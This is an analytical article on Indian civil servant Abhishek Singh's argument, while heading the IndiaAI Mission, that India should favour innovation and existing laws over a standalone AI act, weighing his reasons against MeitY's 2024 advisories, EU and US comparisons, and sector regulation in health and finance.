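# Abhishek Singh on AI regulation: innovation first and no standalone AI law

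## Singh's role and the rules in force when he spoke

Abhishek Singh is an Indian civil servant who headed the IndiaAI Mission until the spring of 2026. The mission is the government programme that pays for computing power, datasets, Indian AI models and safety work. While heading it, Singh argued that India did not yet need a standalone AI law, meaning a single statute written for AI that applies across all sectors. He wanted the government to put innovation first and use existing laws to deal with the harm AI does to people.

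### The offices he held

Singh belongs to the 1995 intake of the Indian Administrative Service, the career corps that fills most senior posts in Indian government. He worked in the states of Uttar Pradesh and Nagaland and later ran several central government digital bodies, according to Elets eGov's short profile *Abhishek Singh*. The cabinet's appointments committee then made him an Additional Secretary, one rank below a ministry's top official, at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). PSU Watch's *ACC clears appointments of several officers at Additional Secretary/Equivalent posts* lists his appointment alongside one to fill a vacancy of 10 November 2023, so his promotion probably dates from about then.

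Singh's portfolio at MeitY covered AI, cybersecurity and digital skills, and he ran the IndiaAI Mission as an additional charge. The Mission began in March 2024 with a five-year budget of about Rs 10,300 crore ($1.3 billion), according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India. On 21 April 2025 Singh also became Director General of the National Informatics Centre, the government's in-house technology agency. He would keep his other two posts, according to the agency's newsletter, *Informatics*.

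The Department of Personnel and Training (2024) had extended his term at the ministry to 20 June 2026 "or until further orders". On 31 March 2026, before that term ended, the appointments committee made him director general of the National Testing Agency, an examinations body under the Ministry of Education. Business Today reported that the committee had not yet named a successor at MeitY, and that the move came a month after an AI summit in India that drew complaints about logistics and security. His transfer was one of a batch of senior transfers, and Business Today did not link it to his views on regulation.

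Singh's views are hard to separate from the government's, because a civil servant who speaks under his official title speaks for a ministry, which answers to a minister. His wording fits this. In June 2025 he said "India's approach has been pro-innovation" and went on to refer to "our approach", as reported in Telangana Today's *India’s approach to AI regulation is pro-innovation* (2025). That October he told a conference in Chennai that "we are prioritising innovation" and regulating only harm, as reported in The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025).

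In December 2025, MeitY's top official, S. Krishnan, also wanted no new AI law unless "absolutely necessary", according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Krishnan called this "my own inclination", so Indian officials sometimes give a personal view alongside the official one, though in his case the two agreed. Singh may well have believed everything he said, but his speeches can't show whether he did, because an official with private doubts would have said much the same.

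### The laws already on the books

The oldest law MeitY relied on is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). It covers online contracts, computer crime, and harms such as phishing and identity theft. Parliament wrote it for computers and electronic records, but Matthan and Javed (2025) explain in *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* that its definition of a "computer resource" is so wide that AI systems probably fall within it.

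The Act's treatment of intermediaries is its most important part for AI-generated content. An intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for someone else, or provides a service concerning those records. Search engines, web hosts, online marketplaces, social networks and cyber cafes all qualify. Section 79 gives intermediaries a safe harbour, which means they are not legally liable for what their users post if they meet certain conditions.

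Many of those conditions are in rules that the government made under the Act in 2021 (the IT Rules). Tripathy (2024) explains in *Analysis*, a lawyer's commentary, that a platform must tell users, in its terms of service or privacy policy, what they may not post. At least once a year, it must remind them that it can end their access and remove the offending material if they do not comply. It must also make "reasonable efforts" to keep prohibited material off its service. A platform that does not do these things can lose the safe harbour and become liable for its users' content.

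In early 2024, Rule 3(1)(b) listed eleven kinds of prohibited material. Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* reproduces the list. The entries include obscene material, content harmful to children, impersonation, misinformation shared knowingly, threats to national security and computer viruses. The last entry is anything that "violates any law for the time being in force", which makes the list open-ended. No entry mentions AI, but a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic image, voice or video of a person) falls under impersonation or misinformation.

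It is less clear how far these rules apply to chatbots, because a chatbot composes text itself rather than carrying what users write, as a social network does. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI systems. Tripathy treats ChatGPT as an intermediary without further argument. The question matters to the claim that existing law is enough, because the platform duties bind only those the law counts as platforms.

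The newest of the three laws is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (the DPDP Act). It governs how organisations handle personal data, and would apply to a company that trains a model on such data without consent. But in November 2024, Mohanty and Sahu still described India as preparing to implement the Act. So for at least part of the time that MeitY officials were pointing to existing law, one of the main laws had been enacted but not fully implemented.

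In March 2025 Singh told an advertising summit in Mumbai that India felt no need for regulation as stringent as the European Union's (Manifest Media, *For AI in India, we don’t feel the need for stringent regulations*, 2025). The EU AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, carry the heaviest duties, which the Act divides between the company that develops a system and the one that uses it. Limited-risk systems mainly have to be identified as AI, and minimal-risk ones face almost no new duties. The Act takes effect in stages, starting with the bans in February 2025. The main difference from the Indian laws is that a European developer of a high-risk system has duties to meet before anyone has come to harm.

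### The advisories of 2023 and 2024

A year before Singh's Mumbai speech, MeitY had briefly taken a stricter approach, issuing an advisory that asked companies to get the government's permission before releasing certain AI models. An advisory is a notice in which the ministry tells companies how it expects them to meet their legal duties.

The first advisories dealt with deepfakes. According to Sinha's *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024), MeitY asked the largest social media companies in November 2023 to remove a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected. On 26 December it sent a broader notice to all intermediaries. The official press release, preserved in Vikaspedia's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023), presents the notice as a call to comply with Rule 3(1)(b), including on deepfakes. The notice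 created no new offence, but the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that platforms which ignored it would be in breach of the IT Rules themselves. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, warned that the ministry would watch how companies behaved over the coming weeks and follow up with "further amendments to the IT Rules and/or the law", Business Standard reported.

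A user then asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Chandrasekhar publicly called its answer a direct violation of the platform rules and of criminal law. Shortly afterwards, on 1 March 2024, MeitY sent *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), a two-page letter signed by Sandip Chatterjee, who coordinated the ministry's cyber law group.

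Most of the letter extended the December notice to AI, but the third item on its list was new. Under it, anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet" was first to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and label the output as possibly wrong. Companies were to comply at once and report back within 15 days. The letter mixed advice with commands. The ministry "advised" platforms to ensure compliance, but it also wrote that release "must" have permission and warned of prosecution under the IT Act and the criminal law.

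Startup founders objected immediately. Several complained that only giant corporations could handle the extra testing and the wait for approval. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", as IPRMENTLAW noted. On 4 March Chandrasekhar posted that the advisory applied to "significant" platforms and not to startups. Later that day he presented the permission as a kind of insurance, saying that a company that put an under-tested model on the public internet risked liability for the harm it caused and could protect itself by asking first.

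Sinha found this explanation hard to reconcile with the law, because he could see no provision that let the government shield a company from liability in exchange for an application. He also asked why startups should go without the protection if it was worth having. The letter also cited no power to demand prior approval. Tripathy objected on practical grounds that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratories for AI models, so nobody could say which models counted as "unreliable", and that MeitY had not explained how to apply. These objections seem decisive against the permission requirement as drafted. They are weaker against prior approval in general, which a statute with defined terms and a working procedure could in principle support.

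MeitY replaced the letter on 15 March, the day before the companies' reports fell due.

| Duty | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Get government permission before releasing under-tested or unreliable models | Yes | Dropped |
| Report to MeitY within 15 days | Yes | Dropped |
| Label such models' output as possibly wrong | Yes | Kept |
| Keep users from sharing unlawful content by means of AI | Yes | Kept |
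| Allow no bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Yes | Kept |
| Put a permanent label or identifier on potential deepfakes and misinformation | Yes | Kept |
| Tell users the consequences of dealing in unlawful content | Yes | Kept |

The new text went further than the old in one respect. The law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) notes that it required platforms to keep their AI tools in line with all other laws in force, where the first letter had named only the IT Act and the IT Rules. The firm also noted that MeitY had left out the ministers' assurances. The replacement still addressed every intermediary and "platform", a word that neither the Act nor the Rules define, but MeitY reportedly sent it to eight large services, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft, according to Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight*.

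Lawyers disagreed about the legal force of the surviving duties. AZB & Partners said the replacement was not binding, because its terms were recommendations and MeitY had not issued it under any provision of the IT Act. The firm added that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had confirmed this, but the statement it cites dates from 4 March and so concerned the earlier letter. Tripathy agreed that the replacement might not be binding by itself but thought it risky to ignore. Much of it spells out what Rule 3 already requires, so a platform that ignored it could be breaking that rule and risk losing its safe harbour.

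Both readings can be right, for different duties. The items on unlawful content and on warning users repeat Rule 3 and have that rule's force. The ban on bias has no such basis, since Rule 3(1)(b) does not list bias, and neither version of the advisory defines it. The requirement to label deepfakes was also largely new, and expensive. AZB & Partners noted that watermarks are easy to remove and that MeitY had not endorsed any particular method.

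Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers and scholars on condition of anonymity and found that the government did not have one view on regulating AI. This may explain why a ministry that professed a light touch issued the first letter. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI, but at around the same time MeitY published plans for a Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". One official suggested to them that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea. Another, who had helped to frame AI policy, complained that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks.

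The remark about another agency could be true, but it deserves some caution. It comes from a single unnamed official, at a time when the advisory had become an embarrassment. The letter also went out on MeitY's letterhead, and MeitY's junior minister defended it in public. *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) gives a more generous reading of the affair, citing the quick withdrawal as evidence of agility.

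Singh did not sign the March letter, and he appears to have made no public comment on it or its replacement. It is unknown whether he argued against the permission requirement inside the ministry or helped to drop it.

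## Singh's reasons for not having an AI Act yet

Singh made his fullest public case against an AI Act in a video address to the advertising summit in Mumbai on 19 March 2025. He repeated parts of it over the next seven months, though his reasons varied.

### What he claimed and when

Singh opposed passing an AI Act for the time being, and he opposed regulating the technology itself, as distinct from its uses. He still accepted some regulation. Manifest Media quoted him as saying that the government was "not imposing an overarching AI Act just yet" but was not "blind to regulation", and that a harmful application or model would be rejected. He also said advertisers should disclose AI-generated images and virtual influencers. He wanted the industry to try regulating itself first, but said the government might have to step in if that failed.

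Manifest Media quoted Singh in Mumbai as saying that India was following "a no-legal approach but with strong stipulations", which seems to contradict this. He probably said "techno-legal", the government's term for using technical tools such as watermarking alongside legal rules. One of his examples of the approach was India's data protection law. He also used "techno-legal" that September to describe a government committee's recommendations on AI, in an interview for the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) for India and the World* (2025), an issue of a government science magazine.

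Singh had focused on harm before the Mumbai speech. As chief executive of the National e-Governance Division, another MeitY body, he told a technology summit in Delhi that the government saw AI regulation from the "point of user harm", according to ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI*.

In Mumbai, Singh used the phrases "at this stage" and "just yet", which made his claim one about timing. On 3 June 2025, at a consultation on UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is for AI, he spoke of "light-touch regulation with the objective of preventing harm", and Telangana Today quoted no such qualifier. He used none in the September interview either, where he presented minimal restriction as a general principle. On 7 October he again referred to timing, telling a conference organised by IIT Madras, an engineering institute in Chennai, what might happen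 if regulations "take over at this stage", as The Week reported. His wording varied over these months without a steady trend.

In Mumbai Singh talked mostly about the cost of compliance, but by the autumn he was warning that regulation would help big technology companies. His target also became less specific. In March he objected to an "overarching" European-style Act, and in October to "the regulations" in general.

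Singh did not say in any of these statements what would end the present stage, such as a certain amount of harm, a more mature Indian industry or more capable models. Without such a test, an official could keep saying "not yet" for years, and a later AI law would not prove Singh wrong. By July 2026, S. Krishnan, still MeitY's top official, thought the time had probably come for separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

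Singh did not mention an AI Act in several interviews from early 2026. He discussed computing power, Indian-language models and investment with Voice&Data, a technology magazine, and *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (Mehta, 2026) covers similar topics. On a podcast recorded for Davos, he included regulation among the layers of AI that India was building, according to The American Bazaar. The lack of any mention of an Act is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, because the interviewers mainly asked about India's AI summit that February.

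Many people in India shared Singh's conclusion. In 2024, Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that the country did not need a comprehensive AI law "at least for now". People disagreed much more about how new the risks were and how far current laws could deal with them, so Singh's reasons need more scrutiny than his conclusion.

### The cost of compliance

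Singh said in Mumbai that regulation as stringent as the EU's would raise compliance costs and hinder startups and researchers. He wanted Indian companies to focus on innovation "rather than being burdened by compliance requirements".

Some Indian founders agree with Singh. In Murali Krishnan's *India charts its own course on AI regulation* (2025), Yash Shah, who runs a software company, said that a Bengaluru startup could deploy an AI model for assessing loans faster under India's voluntary safeguards than under the EU's mandatory risk classification. None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed wanted a standalone AI law. Shah and these representatives know their own businesses, but they would also bear the costs of a law, and neither they nor Singh gave a figure for those costs.

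When the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and perhaps €3,000 to €7,500 more on verification. The total is roughly 5 to 9% of the system's value, which would be a nuisance to most startups but would not usually put them out of business. However, these figures are a forecast by the body that was proposing the law, and actual costs could be a good deal higher, especially for a firm with no legal staff.

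The EU's later moves to relax its AI Act give Singh some support. Entrepreneur India's *India’s AI Guidelines Adopt A Softer Approach But With Scope And Limitations* cites reports that the EU was considering softer rules and an extra year for companies to comply with those on the highest-risk systems. But the pressure came from businesses and the US government, so it shows that companies thought the Act was worth opposing, but doesn't show how much it costs them.

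A bigger problem with Singh's argument is that he compares having no AI Act with having one of the strictest available, when India could pass a much narrower law. A law that only settled who is liable when an AI system causes harm would require little paperwork, and it might save companies money by making their legal position clear. *Notes from the Asia Pacific region India weighs AI legislation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that a central law could bring structure and clarity to India's growing mix of principles, sector requirements and court actions.

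Not having a statute also has drawbacks, such as the confusion over the scope of the March 2024 advisory. The Singapore research institute ISAS considered this confusion the advisory's main fault.

Going without an AI Act also saves less for firms that sell abroad. The EU AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems on the European market, wherever they are based. Singh told Voice&Data that he wanted India to become the "go-to place" for outsourced AI work. Indian firms doing this work for European clients may have to meet European requirements whether or not India passes its own AI law.

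Singh's defenders can reply that a narrow, clear law would be hard to draft. One scholar told Mohanty and Sahu that an omnibus law might lack the nuance and context that AI requires, and an industry representative warned that "urgency will create problematic regulation". These seem to be good reasons to take time over a law, but they do not show that every AI Act would be a heavy burden on startups.

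### Whether regulation helps big technology companies

In October 2025 Singh said that regulating now might mean "giving some advantage to the big tech" while restraining India's own industry and researchers. He had already said in his interview for the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser that overly strict barriers would "favor large players".

The reasoning depends on fixed costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a law costs every AI developer, whatever its size, $200,000 a year in testing, documentation and legal advice. The last column shows the cost if the law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

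| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $2 million | $200,000 (10% of revenue) | Nothing |
| Mid-sized company | $600 million | $200,000 (0.03%) | $200,000 (0.03%) |
| Very large company | $200 billion | $200,000 (0.0001%) | $200,000 (0.0001%) |

If the law covers everyone, complying costs the startup a tenth of its revenue and the very large company a negligible share. A large company probably has more systems to document, but even if its bill were fifty times the startup's, it would come to 0.005% of revenue. So Singh is right about a law that puts the same duties on every developer.

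With the threshold, the startup instead pays nothing and could grow 250-fold before the law applied to it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a threshold of this kind. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU AI Act has no such general exemption, but it sets lower maximum fines for small firms and allows them simpler technical documentation.

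A law like New York's would affect very few Indian companies. In *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*, Sharma (2026) reports Singh as saying that India was not in the race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, and that its priority was systems that work for its whole population. His argument about big technology companies therefore does not count against an Indian law limited to the most advanced models, because nearly all the companies it covered would be foreign.

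But exempting small developers works better for some harms than for others. Only a few very rich companies can train the most advanced models, so a law with a revenue threshold would still cover nearly all the developers that matter for those models. A five-person company, though, can make an app that produces fake nude images or sell a biased tool for screening job applicants. An Indian law against such harms would lose much of its effect if it exempted startups, but if it covered them, they would face the fixed costs that worry Singh. Legislators could reduce this problem, but not remove it, by keeping compliance cheap for small firms.

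The companies' own behaviour is mixed evidence on whether regulation helps large firms. A few have asked for it, as might be expected if it did. Mohanty and Sahu report that Microsoft advocated new laws for "highly capable AI foundation models" and that a Google president called AI "too important not to regulate". But large firms also lobbied to soften the EU Act. In October 2026 Sandip Patel, who heads IBM in India and South Asia, praised India for regulating without stifling innovation and investment, according to IANS's *India regulating AI without stifling innovation and investment* (2026). None of this refutes Singh, since a large company can dislike a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more, but it does suggest that foreign companies are comfortable with light regulation too.

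One scholar, speaking to Mohanty and Sahu, called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits established companies. Large firms already have more money, data and computing power, and not regulating them does nothing to reduce these advantages. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research firm Digital Futures Lab, complained to the journalist Krishnan that the government's guidelines did not discuss market concentration.

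Singh did worry about concentration worldwide, and said at the Delhi summit that without a global framework, AI might be confined to certain companies and countries. So he thought rules could spread AI's benefits internationally but might concentrate them at home. These views are compatible if the global rules mainly cover access to computing power and data, and the domestic rules mainly cover developers' duties. However, in the September interview he also wanted the global framework to ensure "rigorous testing", and testing is one of the costs he did not want Indian startups to bear.

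### Whether existing laws are enough

Singh's third reason was that existing laws could already address "current risks" such as deepfakes and misinformation. In Mumbai he named the IT Act and the Indian Penal Code, although a new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, had already replaced the Penal Code on 1 July 2024. This error has little effect on his argument, because the new code keeps the offences that prosecutors would be most likely to use against the maker of a deepfake, including forgery, defamation and cheating by impersonation.

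Singh's examples, impersonation and misinformation, are among the easiest AI harms to fit under existing law because both are on the IT Rules' list of prohibited content. Bias is not on the list and is harder to fit. Singh discussed it at some length in the same session, calling it "an inherent challenge" and saying that image generators tend to draw doctors as men and nurses as women. He said the government was working with research institutions on tools to detect bias. Such tools could help a careful developer, but they would give no remedy to someone a biased system had rejected for a job.

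Liability is also unsettled. Several experts told Mohanty and Sahu that Indian law needed a significant update to clarify who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Pawan Duggal, a cybersecurity expert, told the journalist Krishnan that he wants a dedicated AI law partly for this reason.

One activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's own use of AI needed "immediate intervention" because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights, and called for a review of facial recognition in public services. In the September interview, Singh praised face matching for airline passengers and pensioners, and AI that helps police estimate crowd sizes, which are uses that rules for online platforms do not cover.

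Some lawyers object to waiting for harm. One of them told Mohanty and Sahu that regulation should be based on risk, because a rule based on harm applies only once "the harm has already occurred". This objection is serious where the damage is hard to undo, as with a fake sexual video that thousands of people have already seen, but weaker where the threat of punishment deters people in advance, as criminal law is meant to do. Singh also accepted that regulators should check AI tools before use in high-risk areas such as healthcare, so he was not proposing to wait for harm in every case.

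Singh's best defense is that the government can amend existing rules faster than Parliament can pass a new Act. It did so in February 2026, when it required platforms to take down AI-generated content within three hours of an order from a court or competent authority, according to The Pioneer. But the amendment also suggests that the rules in force in March 2025 were not quite adequate, even for deepfakes. His claim is most defensible in a modest form, that India could deal with the harms he named by applying and updating its existing laws. He did not show that it could deal with other harms this way.

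### Talent and startups

Singh's last point was that India's "key strength" was its AI talent and startups. He did not state the conclusion, which seems to be that rules that burden startups would hurt India where it is strongest.

As evidence for the strength, he cited India's rank for AI skills and its share of AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but he was not consistent about either. In Mumbai he said that Stanford University's 2024 AI Index ranked India first in the world for AI skill penetration, which measures how common AI skills are among a country's workers. In September he said that India ranked first in the 2025 edition. By about March 2026, according to Swissnex's *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, he was saying that the same 2025 edition ranked India second, behind the United States. He gave India's share of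 AI projects on GitHub as 24% in March 2025 and 20% that September. India does well on any of these figures, but they measure how widespread AI skills and projects are, and a country can score highly on both without having many companies that build leading products.

Singh said in Press Information Bureau's *AI Is a Horizontal, Cross-Cutting Technology That Can Transform Lives* (2025) that talent was India's biggest advantage, but he acknowledged gaps in the other things needed to build AI, which were computing power, good datasets and sustained investment. Two years before the September interview, he said, India had only 600 GPUs, the specialised chips developers use to train AI models. The IndiaAI Mission had since made nearly 34,000 available at about Rs 65 an hour each, compared with $2.50 to $3 elsewhere. When the Mission invited proposals for Indian foundation models, which are large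 general-purpose models used to build other products, it received 506 and chose four in the first round.

Singh told Voice&Data that many promising AI startups move to the West because it is easier to raise money there. By his account, they were leaving for capital, not to escape Indian rules. Regulation therefore looks like a secondary problem, since avoiding an AI Act would not have given them chips, data or investors.

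Still, a company that is short of money is least able to afford a new expense, and people who can easily move abroad may leave if conditions at home get worse. An AI Act could therefore have done some harm even if it was not the main obstacle. The amount of harm again depends on what the Act would have required and whom it would have exempted, so the point about talent makes Singh's argument about costs more urgent but is not really a separate reason.

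### The comparison with the EU, the US and China

Singh told the Mumbai audience that India was finding its own approach to AI regulation, different from those of the EU, the United States and China. The EU, he said, had legislated first and had one of the most stringent systems. The United States was inclined to foster AI's growth "rather than stopping it", which he considered friendlier to innovation. He said China had made great progress with models such as the low-cost DeepSeek, but that its technology and regulation were too different from India's to compare directly.

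Singh's description of the US in this comparison was reasonable when he gave it, but it is now out of date. In July 2026, S. Krishnan said the US had once been the loudest voice against regulating AI but was now "regulating access to certain frontier models" (the most advanced ones), according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

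China is the harder case for Singh. Mohanty and Sahu describe its approach as "technology-specific rules", which is close to the regulation of the technology itself that he rejected. Yet China produced DeepSeek, the model he praised. Its success shows that a country can have binding AI rules and still build competitive models, though DeepSeek might have done even better without them.

Singh still had some reason to resist the comparison. Chinese developers' home market is largely closed to their main American rivals, while Indian startups compete with those rivals directly. If a protected Chinese company and an Indian one faced the same cost, the Chinese company could pass it on to its customers, but the Indian one might lose its business.

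## How harm would be handled without an AI Act

Singh proposed leaving each kind of harm to a body that already dealt with it, rather than passing an AI Act. Police and courts would use the general laws against crime and unlawful online content, and sector regulators would oversee AI in their own fields. He also wanted regulators to evaluate high-risk tools before use, advertisers to regulate themselves, and researchers to build tools for detecting bias and fakes.

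### Sector regulators and the traffic analogy

In a speech in Chennai in October 2025, Singh said that if an AI application harmed people in any sector, that sector's regulator would deal with it. The Week reported two examples, the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR) for healthcare and the Reserve Bank of India for financial services. A month earlier, he had explained the model to Ojasvi Gupta in the interview *Sector-driven model to guide India’s AI rules*. According to a summary of that interview by Accuracy Shipping Limited, a logistics company, some countries are considering a central AI regulator, while in India each field's regulator would decide how people could deploy AI tools in that field.

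The two accounts differ on whether a regulator decides how a tool enters use, before any harm occurs, or steps in afterwards, as in the October version. In Mumbai that March, Singh had favoured acting early, at least for some tools. "Just as vehicles need certification and drivers require licenses," he said, regulators would evaluate AI tools before deployment, "especially in high-risk areas like healthcare", according to Manifest Media.

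Singh's idea is stricter than "light touch" suggests. Yash Shah, the software founder, told DW that the EU's approach was like airport security and India's like metro security, which keeps people moving. By that comparison, certifying every vehicle model before sale is closer to the EU's approach. In one respect Singh's idea goes further than the EU AI Act, which lets the developers of most high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit check their own compliance. It also resembles the permission that MeitY demanded and then dropped in March 2024, though Singh would have limited it to high-risk fields and left it to regulators who know them.

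The analogy has a weakness as an argument against a standalone law. India certifies vehicles and licenses drivers under the Motor Vehicles Act, a single statute that covers one technology whatever business the owner is in. Singh could answer that older sector statutes already give regulators the power to evaluate AI tools, which is true in some sectors, including healthcare.

### Advertising and technical tools

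Singh wanted advertising to try self-regulation first, and he left the details to industry experts and the Advertising Standards Council of India. The government would step in if self-regulation failed or if the industry "collectively calls for stronger AI regulations". The second condition is a weak safeguard, since advertisers would be asking for limits on themselves. Singh's preference was in line with general policy. In a paper on self-regulation written for IIT Madras, Mohanty describes the Indian government as strongly in favour of it for AI.

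Singh expected technical tools to partly substitute for rules. He listed deepfake detectors, watermarks and privacy-preserving software, and said advertisers would be able to test campaigns with such tools before release. Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, describes the techno-legal approach as building legal principles into AI systems, according to Free Press Journal's *India Ready To Adopt Techno-Legal Approach To AI Governance*. His office argues in a white paper, summarised by Independent Directors Databank (2026), that "command-and-control" laws alone cannot keep up with AI.

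Singh appears to have said "techno-legal" where Manifest Media printed "no-legal", though this is an inference. The same article prints "AI Coach", probably for AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's platform for datasets and tools, so its writer may have misheard him more than once. His minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used "techno-legal" at Davos in January 2026, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026). Vaishnaw wanted deepfake detectors accurate enough to stand up in court. A detector can help prove a case, but the court still needs a law under which to decide it.

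### The AI Safety Institute

Singh called the AI Safety Institute one of India's key institutions for this work. The government announced it in January 2025, and the IndiaAI Mission incubates it, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). Under its hub-and-spoke design, the Mission invites proposals and selects projects, and universities, research institutes, companies and civil society groups carry them out.

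Its output so far consists mainly of research projects. In October 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced five:

- IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are working on deepfake detection.
- IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh are working on fake audio, video and handwritten signatures.
- IIT Kharagpur is building a detector for fake voices in real time.
- Digital Futures Lab and Karya are measuring gender bias in language models for agriculture.
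- Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad are building a tool that tests generative AI for security flaws.

New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, reported that eight projects were under way in March 2026 and that the tools were still in development. Ease My Prep, an exam-preparation site, later summarized an official release and listed thirteen approved projects, including work on bias-free medical AI and on removing learned data from models.

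The institute appears to have no power to compel anyone. It grew out of a funding programme, and India has no enforcement body or procedure dedicated to the misuse of AI, according to the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in India*. The institute could develop a test for bias, but a regulator with legal powers would have to make companies use it.

### A deepfake advertisement

Suppose a scammer makes a video in which a famous businessman appears to recommend a trading app, and a viewer loses Rs 50,000 by sending it to the app. The scammer has committed cheating by impersonation, so the police can act under the criminal code and the IT Act. The platform that carried the video risks losing its safe harbour if it ignores its duties, and since February 2026 it has had three hours to obey an official order to remove AI-generated content.

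Nearly all of this happens after the viewer has lost the money. Singh acknowledged in Mumbai that fraudsters were luring people with deceptive advertisements. The preventive steps he named were awareness campaigns by banks and the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre. Disclosure rules for advertisers would not help, because a fraudster has no reason to label a fake. Even if the scammer is convicted, the viewer gets the money back only if someone traces it in time.

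An AI Act would probably add little here, because the conduct is already illegal and the hard part is finding the people responsible, who may be abroad. Singh's position is strongest in cases like this one.

### A hospital's diagnostic software

Suppose a hospital uses software that flags possible lung cancer on chest X-rays for a radiologist, and it misses a tumour. Singh said in October that ICMR would be the main regulator of healthcare AI. But the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), part of the health ministry, licenses such software together with state licensing authorities.

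India has regulated software as a medical device since 2020, according to MedTech Spectrum's *India MDSW Reference* (2026), so these rules already applied when Singh spoke. CDSCO's *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) lists AI tools for cancer screening among the products covered. It refers readers to ICMR's 2023 ethical guidelines on AI in healthcare but gives ICMR no role in licensing. Singh's September answer, that the health ministry would govern medical AI, was more accurate.

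CDSCO sorts devices into four classes, from A (low risk) to D (high risk). For software that works independently of any hardware device, the class depends mainly on how ill the patient may be and how directly the output affects treatment:

| Patient's condition | Software diagnoses or treats | Software guides the next step in care | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | D | C | B |
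| Serious | C | B | A |
| Not serious | B | A | A |

The X-ray tool is in Class C because it guides care in a critical condition. Kaur (2026), in *India Tightens Rules on AI Health Software; Licences Now Required*, reported that CDSCO had placed AI tools for diagnosing certain conditions in that class. The developer needs a licence from the central authority before selling the tool. If it is a new kind of tool, the developer must first get permission to test it on patients. After the sale, the developer must watch for declining accuracy and get approval for changes that could affect safety. According to National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026), developers who trained a model abroad may also have to show that it works on Indian patients.

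This is almost literally vehicle certification, and it does not need an AI Act, though some of the detail is recent. Nishith Desai Associates' *The Next Frontier in MedTech Regulation* points out that India had no defined way of tracking changes to medical software after deployment. CDSCO published its draft guidance on 21 October 2025, two weeks after Singh's speech, and the final version in July 2026.

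The licensing rules do not cover hospital software that only handles appointments or billing, or general wellness apps. They also do not compensate the patient with the missed tumour, who would have to bring a claim against the hospital or the developer and show which of them was at fault.

### The Reserve Bank's work on AI

Finance is the most developed example of the model Singh described. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank announced an eight-member committee on responsible AI in finance, which included Singh. In its report, published by the Reserve Bank of India (2025) the following August, the committee made 26 recommendations and adopted "Innovation over Restraint" as one of its seven principles. It found existing laws "sufficient to address current risks", which is very close to what Singh had said in Mumbai, but the finding is not independent support for his view because he was a member.

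In the surveys behind the report, 127 of 612 banks and other financial firms were using or developing AI. Of those 127, 35% checked for bias, and only during development. Just 18% kept audit logs, and 14% monitored their models' performance in real time. These firms have an active and powerful regulator, so sector regulation had not by itself produced good controls.

In a second, more detailed survey, 85% of respondents wanted a regulatory framework. This fits poorly with Singh's argument that rules burden business, but banks are used to supervision and may have wanted guidance from the Reserve Bank more than a new Act of Parliament.

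The Reserve Bank issued that guidance on 3 December 2026, almost exactly two years after announcing the committee. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), firms remain accountable for the results of any model they use, including one they bought, and should validate it independently even if the seller has done so. A board committee should approve high-risk models, and staff should be able to override AI systems or switch them off.

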